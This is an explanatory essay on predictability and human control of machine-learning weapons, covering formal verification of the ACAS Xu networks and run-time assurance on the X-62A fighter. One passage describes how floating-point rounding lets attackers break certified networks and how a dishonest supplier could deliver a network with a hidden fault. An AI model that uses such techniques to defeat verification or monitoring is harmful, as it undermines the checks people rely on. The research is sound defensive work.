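# Can machine-learning weapons be made fully predictable, or must safety rest on human understanding and control?

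## What predictability and control mean for a weapon that learns

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Air-defence guns on warships have autonomous modes for shooting down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect a radar signal that matches a stored signature, then dive on its source. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2017 survey that found 49 existing weapons able to select and attack targets on their own. Such weapons generally ran on simple rules that programmers had written.

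A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. It can pick out vehicles in cluttered images, a task for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. But because no person wrote the rule the model applies, people can't simply read it. States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and participants disagree about how to make them safe. Some expect better engineering, testing and mathematical proof to make these weapons predictable enough to trust. Others don't expect such a guarantee and want safety to rest on people who understand the weapon and restrict its use.

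### How a recognition model learns, and when it stops

To build a recogniser for armoured vehicles, engineers collect images and people label each one as a tank, a lorry or neither. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training image, the formula turns pixel values into a score for every label, an error measure compares the scores with the human label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the errors on the training images become small. The engineers then run the model on images they held back from training, and the share it labels correctly is the test accuracy.

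Most image models begin with convolutions. A small grid of weights slides across the picture, computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it at each position, and passes the resulting map to the next stage. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts this with the older practice of having specialists choose the inputs by hand. A psychiatrist who picks cortical thickness out of a brain scan can explain why it matters, but a convolutional network learns its features from data, and it is often hard to say what they represent.

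This procedure does not guarantee that the score depends on the property the engineers had in mind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) retells the best-known illustration, a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow in the background. The computer scientists who built it had chosen the photographs to produce that fault, so the example shows that a good score can rest on the wrong feature, but not how often this happens. A similar story about tanks and cloudy skies has circulated for years, and the paper rightly qualifies it with "allegedly". A fault of this kind stays hidden until the conditions of use differ from those of training and testing, a change engineers call distribution shift.

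A frozen model keeps the weights it had when testing ended, but a model that keeps learning in the field adjusts its weights in response to sensor data, so after the first adjustment the test results no longer describe the model in use. The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the CCW's experts, called retesting constantly learning systems impossible. According to a US defence study, the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), existing test methods were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts." Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take no side on whether states should permit autonomous weapons, but they think a weapon that rewrites its program in real time almost certainly cannot go through the testing that fielding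 requires. They therefore object to any definition that makes field learning part of what "autonomous" means, because it would settle in advance the debate over whether to permit these weapons.

There is little left to argue about on field learning, so the dispute worth having is about frozen models. Armed forces will still want to correct faults in these models and add new targets. Wallach pointed out that every fix can change behaviour elsewhere, so each version needs its own extensive tests. He added that no military could afford this for systems under continual upgrade. He gave no figures, and this claim is weaker than his point about field learning because it depends on money and patience, which can both change.

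### Reliability and the three kinds of predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what the system will do in a particular circumstance. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a weapon that fails every time it rains is predictable, but it is unreliable in a wet country.

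The opposite case, a reliable system that fails unexpectedly, is more dangerous. Suppose, for example, that two recognisers each label 1,000 test images, 950 from clear days and 50 from fog, and each makes 20 mistakes.

| | Errors in clear weather (950 images) | Errors in fog (50 images) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 0 | 20 | 98% |
| Recogniser B | 19 | 1 | 98% |

A and B have the same overall error rate in the test, about 2 per cent. In a valley where half the days are foggy, B would still err about 2 per cent of the time, but A would err on 40 per cent of foggy images and so on about 20 per cent of all images, ten times the advertised rate. If the testers never recorded the weather, nobody will expect this increase, including the manufacturer. If they did record it, A becomes the better weapon, because a commander can forbid its use in fog, whereas B's errors follow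 no pattern that a commander could plan for. The table shows no errors for A in 950 clear-weather trials, but by a standard statistical rule that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about one in 300. That bound holds only for clear-weather images like the ones in the test.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of predictability that help sort such cases. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or on its training data. Recogniser A lacks it in the valley. Operational predictability is how well one can foresee what the system will do in a particular place and mission, which depends on the model and also on conditions such as the weather, enemy decoys, how long the weapon flies and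 what crosses its path. Predictability of effects is how well one can foresee consequences such as who and what the weapon will hit. These can be unforeseen even when a recogniser correctly identifies a tank and the mission goes to plan, because a family may be sheltering behind the tank.

A year earlier, the ICRC had used a simpler distinction between the process by which a weapon functions and the outcome of using it. Its examples show that the outcome can be unpredictable even when the process is predictable. An anti-personnel landmine may go off every time something over a certain weight presses on it, but the person who laid it does not know who will step on it or when. Similarly, the user of an anti-radar loitering munition knows what kind of signal will trigger it, but not which radar will emit that signal, where, or who will be nearby. Some unpredictability of effects therefore comes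 with autonomy itself, whatever the software, and machine learning adds uncertainty about the process.

A frozen network involves no chance. It is ordinary arithmetic, so the same pixels on the same hardware should give the same score every time. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts neural networks with "deterministic software", but this wording is loose because the problem it describes doesn't require randomness. Tiny changes in the input can produce wild changes in the output, and typically no formal theory rules them out. The user also never knows the pixels in advance, so an engineer could compute the model's answer for any one image and still not know what the weapon will do in use. Nobody can tabulate the outputs beforehand either, because a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number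 more than 24,000 digits long.

### Understandability and human control

Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why a system behaves as it does and where it will fail. The designer of recogniser A may understand it well while the lieutenant who launches it does not. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that neither predictability nor understandability is a fixed or universally measurable quality of a machine, since both vary with the user and the surroundings. A certificate that called a weapon "95 per cent predictable" would therefore mean very little unless it specified the user and the surroundings.

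Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, addresses how much a user must understand in *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi ask that the user be able to state, before using a weapon, which external conditions will cause it to apply force. These conditions make up the weapon's target profile. The user does not need to read code, just as people on a video call do not need to know how the platform works. The operator of a heat-seeking weapon can meet this requirement by saying what temperature and shape will set it off. The requirement is harder to meet with a learned tank recogniser, because the operator may be able to say only that it attacks things resembling, in some unexplained way, the tanks in its training set. Moyes suggests that such a model might be an unacceptable basis for a target profile,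 and he rejects outright any weapon that changes its profile after activation.

Human control is the ability of responsible people to anticipate, limit and stop what a weapon does. The ability to stop it gets the most attention but is the weakest of the three. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in and a working means of doing so. The supervisor must also have some idea of what the machine is about to do in order to judge when to intervene. Supervision therefore requires some of the predictability it is meant to compensate for. People also trust machines too readily (automation bias) and may shift moral responsibility for a decision on to them.

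Diplomats and campaigners settled on the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they want to preserve. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" kept the dialogue going. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to remove some of that ambiguity. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own.

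The first, tracking, requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. The system would register children at the target if and only if they were there, and it would hold fire whenever their presence was a reason for the commander to do so. Tracking therefore depends on how a system would respond to cases outside its test set. The husky classifier fails however well it scores on its test images, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

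The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human involved in designing or using the system who properly understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver, for example, is unfit to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a pilot who must defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in the last seconds has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action. The designers have a duty to make that check possible, and if they neglect it, responsibility for an accident may trace to them.

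The account does not specify whose reasons the weapon must track, so they may be a designer's or a legislator's, and a weapon under meaningful human control can still serve a bad cause. It also requires a "reasonable threshold" of reliability in tracking without naming one. Ratti, who adapts both conditions to the use of machine learning in science, treats them as matters of degree, which seems right for weapons too. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that the concept of meaningful human control remains vague and contested among lawyers. The two conditions are also useful here because neither camp can meet them alone. Engineers have to demonstrate whether a recogniser tracks children or snow, but whether anyone understood it well enough to answer for it depends on the people involved.

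### What the law asks of the person who attacks

Both camps accept international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, as the standard. Its basic rules on attacks appear in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and in their essentials they bind all states as custom. Distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives, and it prohibits weapons that they cannot direct at a specific military objective. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm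 would be excessive. These rules require foresight from commanders and planners. The ICRC infers that they will find it difficult to meet these duties if they cannot foresee what activating the weapon will do. It is less settled whether they also need to know why the weapon does it. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether a process whose outcome nobody can explain can count as discriminating at all.

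### Two positions on where safety should come from

The strongest version of the engineering position compares models with soldiers, who are also opaque. Engineers can inspect a frozen model's weights and run it through a million simulated checkpoints before deployment, which nobody can do with a soldier. When the model fails, they can reproduce the failure, correct it and test again. Even *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which is otherwise pessimistic about making advanced systems safe, accepts that people can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. Where testing is not enough, engineers may be able to rely on proof or enforced limits on the system's actions. Human supervision can also fail, and the ICRC notes that supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them.

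*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* recommends addressing the unpredictability of neural networks through extensive validation across many scenarios, including rare and hostile ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests large language models on military decisions, says that unpredictability may be inherent in these models but that thorough evaluation can still reduce the problem.

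Article 36 and the ICRC take the other position. They argue that the law applies to people, and that a person who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot make the judgement the law requires, however well the weapon performs on average. A test score covers only the conditions the testers thought of, and in any particular attack the enemy is trying to create others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that autonomy makes opacity more dangerous, because an opaque recogniser with authority to engage can cause mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. It accepts that technical and institutional fixes can partly help. The ICRC (2022) therefore wants limits on types of target, on duration and area, and on use where civilians are present. It also recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently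 understand, predict and explain.

The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. A commander who keeps recogniser A out of the fog relies on human judgement, but can exercise it only because a tester recorded the weather during testing. The camps disagree about whether that kind of knowledge is enough. An engineer may say that a user needs only a thorough map of when a model succeeds and fails. Moyes's test requires knowledge of the conditions that trigger force, which a table of error rates does not supply. The engineer's answer is plausible for a narrow task in a stable setting, such as missile defence at sea, where testers can sample most of what the weapon will meet, but much less plausible for a town.

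Minor reports that some participants in the debate suggest the technology behind these weapons can reach "some level of perfection", but she names none of them, and neither of the two engineering works above makes that claim. The framework on assurance states that one cannot test every condition. Wallach had dismissed the idea of perfect predictability in 2016, remarking that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable and everything else is a matter of degree. The remaining questions are how much predictability anyone can demonstrate, for which conditions, and who carries the risk that is left over. The wording now before states in Geneva concerns much the same issue.

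Wallach's statement was an early attempt to answer that question. He treated autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in unexpected ways even when nobody has made a mistake. He saw no way except exhaustive testing to find out whether a given weapon would do so. He then measured risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so unpredictability that might be acceptable in a platform for a machine gun becomes intolerable in one that can launch a ballistic missile. From this he argued for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. His measure of risk is sound, but it does not justify the prohibition by itself, because it would permit a weapon with a small enough munition and a low enough probability of a bad event. His case depends on the premise about testing, which is open to challenge wherever engineers can prove something about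 a system without trying every input.

Spazian and colleagues note that it may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet everyone involved knows that all autonomous systems eventually fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason they should have expected the harm.

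## ACAS Xu, a neural network proved to meet its specification

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. Such a proof covers inputs in that range that no tester thought of, so it would answer much of the objection that Article 36 and the ICRC raise against test scores. The best-known proof of this kind for neural networks comes from aviation safety, and it is the strongest evidence for the view that engineering can make learned software predictable.

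ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and outputs advice to hold course or turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype of these networks.

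The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers used nine fixed values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and produces a score for each of five options, which are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, which is tiny by current standards. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the network can still be wrong between any two tested points.

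### A proof by hand

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then applies a function called a ReLU, which returns max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z, and if z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. In either state, the unit's calculation is linear, which makes proof possible.

Consider a toy network with two inputs, the distance d to an intruder and its closing speed s, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output, a warning score y:

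- h₁ = max(0, 2s − d)
- h₂ = max(0, d − s)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The aircraft sounds a warning when y is at least 0.5. Suppose the specification requires a warning whenever the intruder is near (d between 0 and 0.2) and closing fast (s between 0.8 and 1). Interval bounds can check all of the infinitely many such inputs at once. The sum 2s − d is smallest when s is 0.8 and d is 0.2, which gives 1.4, and largest when s is 1 and d is 0, which gives 2. The first unit is therefore always active, and h₁ lies between 1.4 and 2. The sum d − s lies between −1 and −0.6, so the second unit is always inactive and h₂ is 0. So y lies between 1.4 and 2, and the warning sounds for every input in this range.

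Now suppose the specification requires a warning at any distance when s is at least 0.6. The first sum lies between 0.2 and 2, so that unit is still active, but d − s can now be anything from −1 to 0.4. The bounds give y a range of 0.2 to 2.4, which includes values below 0.5, so they can't show whether the network meets the specification. They are too loose because they add the worst cases for the two units, even though those cases occur at different values of d and s.

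The remedy is to consider the second unit's active and inactive states separately. If the unit is active, y = (2s − d) + (d − s) = s, which is at least 0.6. If it is inactive, d is at most s, so y = 2s − d is at least s, and therefore at least 0.6. The property holds in both cases. If the specification allowed s to be as low as 0.4, the property would fail, because s = 0.4 and d = 0.4 give y = 0.4. An engineer could confirm the fault by running the network on this counterexample.

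### Three hundred units

Splitting on every unit of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2 to the power of 300 cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false and repairs them one at a time, while continuing to tighten the interval bounds. It splits on a unit only after five attempts at repair. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough for the bounds to determine the state of the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

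They checked ten properties. The running times below leave out the runs that hit the time limit.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays under a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
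| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
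| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and was inconclusive on 5. The networks therefore met most of a short specification. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, since the network's advice for that input differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

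Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers report that this was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a turn can stay in force when the intruder is already far away. Reluplex found the violations, but only people who knew what the system was for could decide whether the network or the property was wrong.

All ten properties concern the scores and the advice. Whether following the advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Their proofs establish technical predictability within the stated ranges but tell us much less about effects.

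### Hard problems and impossible ones

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a condition on three values:

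1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 0 if all three values are 0, and otherwise 1. The results for n conditions add up to n only if every condition holds, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach n could also solve 3-SAT quickly. This argument concerns the worst case, and on the ACAS Xu networks the nested splits stayed well below 300 deep for every property.

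A stronger objection would be that no method can work, however long it runs. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make an argument of this kind in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starting from the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

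They then imagine terrorists who tamper with the software of self-driving convoys to cause crashes. A military drone lands on suspicious vehicles, inspects their programs, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. For any program B, someone could write vehicle software that reads an input of length n, simulates B for n steps, and executes a malicious instruction if B stops within those steps. Some input triggers the instruction if and only if B eventually stops. A drone that always judged such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Requiring the vehicle's software to run fast doesn't help, because the software described here is fast on every input.

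The theorem is correct but has little bearing on target recognition. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human inspector would do better. More importantly, the theorem concerns arbitrary programs with inputs of unlimited length, whereas a frozen network has a fixed number of inputs and units and no loops. An engineer can in principle go through every pattern of active and inactive units and solve a linear problem for each, and Katz and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes with the right answer. It might take longer than the age of the universe, which is a serious practical obstacle but does not make verification impossible in principle.

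A manufacturer only has to write one program that it can prove safe, not decide whether every possible program is safe. Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons, but if they are developed, they want the law to require producers to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. They also worry that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable malfunction.

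### What verification tools handle now

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the thirteen tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The number of failures is not comparable with the 2017 study's, because the competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks, more widely than that study did. Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the checks it completed. The whole set now takes at most six hours, partly because the tools use graphics processors.

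This weakens Wallach's point about the cost of retesting after every upgrade. Retraining a network voids the old proofs, but an engineer can rerun them all overnight for a network of this size if the specification is already written.

Verification tools have mixed results on larger networks, and the number of inputs matters as much as the number of weights. One set of problems includes networks with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of its 21 problems. Another uses networks with at most 3.8 million weights and 3,072 inputs, which sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. The best tool settled 160 of its 200 problems. This figure understates what the tools can do, because the organisers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

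Making a network easier to verify also lowers its accuracy. The competition report describes networks trained to sort photographs into ten classes and designed specifically to be easy to verify. Their certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool proves that no small change to the pixels alters the label.

| Permitted change to each colour value (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
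|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Both rows describe the same architecture, but the network trained for the stronger guarantee mislabels more than four in ten undisturbed images. A buyer who insists on that guarantee currently gets a much less accurate network, though better training methods may narrow the gap.

The tools can be wrong too. In the competition's main track, eight of them gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. The winner had one such answer and the tool in fourth place had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program can check them. That would bring the field closer to what Englert and colleagues asked for in 2014.

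### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to limited precision after each step. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can break a guarantee. They trained small image networks on two standard datasets and took 32 images from each for which a verifier had proved that no permitted variation would change the label. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the permitted variation closest to changing the label. To this they added random changes of up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range until the network's label changed.

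They tried this in 320 cases across five implementations of the same network arithmetic and succeeded in 82. On the harder dataset, a fast method for graphics processors failed on 25 of 32 images, and another method on the same processor failed on 6. A proof about a network is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software and hardware that will run the network.

How much this matters for a weapon depends on who is attacking. The changes are far too small to produce by painting a decoy and having the weapon view it through a lens, and an ordinary camera that records 256 levels per colour can't represent them. A dishonest supplier is a more realistic threat. Jia and Rinard also built a network that a second verifier certified as stable, although rounding errors could flip its answers. An army that relied on such certificates when accepting networks from contractors could receive one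 with a hidden fault.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying with a slightly larger safety margin guarantees nothing, because the error can exceed the margin. It is sounder to include the worst possible rounding error in the proof, or to restrict the network to coarse values so that rounding can't change the result. Reluplex was also vulnerable to rounding error. The Reluplex paper reports measuring the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and acknowledges that this raised confidence without guaranteeing correctness. PyRAT, a newer tool and one of the three that settled every ACAS Xu check, accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, according to its developers. Rounding is a solvable engineering problem, but users have to check whether their tool handles it.

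### The specification gap

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to write down what the network should do. For ACAS Xu this was easy. Property 5, for example, applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left, and on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft's speeds in stated ranges. It requires that "strong right" have the lowest score. Every term in it is one of the network's own inputs or outputs, so an instruction such as "turn left if an aircraft is here" can be written as a few inequalities.

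Nobody has a formula that defines "is a combatant who has not surrendered" in terms of an image recogniser's inputs, which are pixel values. The formula would have to pick out, from all possible arrays of pixels, those that show such a person. Anyone who had it could install it in the weapon instead of the network. Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to compress a table they already had, but they train image recognisers because no such table exists. Surrender also depends on what a person means by a gesture, and proportionality depends on the military advantage a commander expects, which may not appear in the image.

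Researchers who verify image networks use substitutes for a specification. The most common method is to take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network still gives that label after any small change to the pixels. This rules out one kind of erratic behaviour, but only for images nearly identical to the chosen photographs. In one set of competition problems, the camera may move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof would not have shown the user of recogniser A how it would perform in fog, nor would it have prevented the target-recognition failures that armed forces have met in conditions unlike those the systems were trained on.

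A more ambitious substitute uses a second network that generates images. In the competition's five-input set, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tools then prove that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the true one. The specification is again a few inequalities, but it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover a vehicle under camouflage netting if the generator never produces one.

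Some researchers think the law can be written into code. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes work by Ronald Arkin and others that checks each proposed action against a set of constraints, aiming to guarantee that armed robots always obey the laws of war. The survey also reports that researchers have used model checking, another method of formal verification, to give guarantees about the ethical choices in an autonomous aircraft's plans. Such work can usefully prove, for example, that a weapon never fires while a variable called "surrendered" is true, but the recogniser sets that variable. If it labels a man with raised hands as a fighter taking aim, the weapon can kill him without violating the constraint.

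Constraints work better when they are stated in quantities the weapon can measure directly. Engineers can specify precisely that a weapon must not release a munition outside given coordinates, after a given time or more than twice, and they can try to prove that the software complies. They can also enforce such limits during operation, as they did with the X-62A, a fighter flown by machine-learning software. The ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration are largely of this type, but its proposed limit on use where civilians are present requires somebody or something to recognise the civilians first.

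## The X-62A, a fighter flown by a learned pilot within enforced limits

A learned system can fly an aircraft safely even if nobody has proved anything about its network, provided that simpler software can overrule it. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, uses to test experimental flight controls. Its engineers did not trust the network and limited what it could do with the aircraft, whereas the researchers who studied ACAS Xu checked the network itself.

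### From the simulator to a dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In August 2020 a software agent from the programme beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Such agents typically learn their tactics by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without programmers specifying them. A neural network tries a manoeuvre in simulation, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward over thousands or millions of attempts.

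In December 2022, four developers loaded their agents onto the X-62A and flew them over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but notes "some differences" from the simulations, a mild case of distribution shift. According to an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that some revisions took only a day.

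In September 2023 an agent fought a crewed F-16 in tests that DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first of their kind in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in little more than a second.

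Officials declined to say who won, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a forum that December that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) doesn't make clear whether he meant these flights. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for the AI's safety than for its skill.

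Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the agent. Kohler writes that they never had to do so during the dogfights, which leaves open what happened on the earlier flights and how often the automatic protections cut in. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, as saying that the agents broke none of the training rules in the whole campaign. That is encouraging, but 21 clean flights are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation on up to about one flight in eight. Even this estimate assumes that the same agent flew every time, and the software kept changing.

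### How run-time assurance works

The team could risk flying unproven software because the aircraft has a protection system from the 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that the agents were "completely unproven robots" and that every test still counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

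Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common design with an untrusted primary controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted backup. The backup does one simple thing, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. Many times a second, the system goes through the following steps:

1. The primary controller, here the learned agent, proposes a command.
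2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If so, the switch lets the command through. If not, it discards the command and gives the backup control.

Suppose the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover. Every command that passes the check leads to another such state. When a command fails the check, the backup takes over from the current state, where recovery is still possible. The backup can therefore always recover the aircraft. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so it still holds when engineers replace the agent.

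Consider an altitude floor of 300 m. The aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, and the backup can accelerate it upwards at 20 m/s² after allowing for gravity. The descent stops after five seconds, and the height lost is v²/2a = 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 m. The backup must therefore take over at 550 m. The handover height rises steeply with the rate of descent:

| Rate of descent | Height lost during recovery | Backup takes over at |
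|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 62.5 m | 362.5 m |
| 100 m/s | 250 m | 550 m |
| 200 m/s | 1,000 m | 1,300 m |

A monitor that only compared the altitude with the 300 m floor would act too late. An aircraft at 310 m that is dropping at 100 m/s is still above the floor, but this backup can't stop its descent until 60 m. The monitor must also allow for the aircraft's fall before the next check, which is 10 m at ten checks a second. If the aircraft first has to roll upright, it loses another 100 m for each second of rolling.

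The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can pull up as hard as the calculation assumes. If it manages 15 m/s² instead of 20, it needs 333 m to recover and bottoms out at 217 m, well below the floor. A cautious engineer would plan for 15 and hand over control at 633 m, which leaves the agent less room to fight. Hobbs and colleagues describe ways to include such uncertainty in the calculation, but the engineer still has to know how large it can be.

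A safety system can also adjust the network's command instead of switching to a backup. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, plan a hypothetical test in which a filter changes the command only as much as the limits require, to make corrections smoother. Systems that do switch can use a complex backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks made during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, F-16s provably avoid collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

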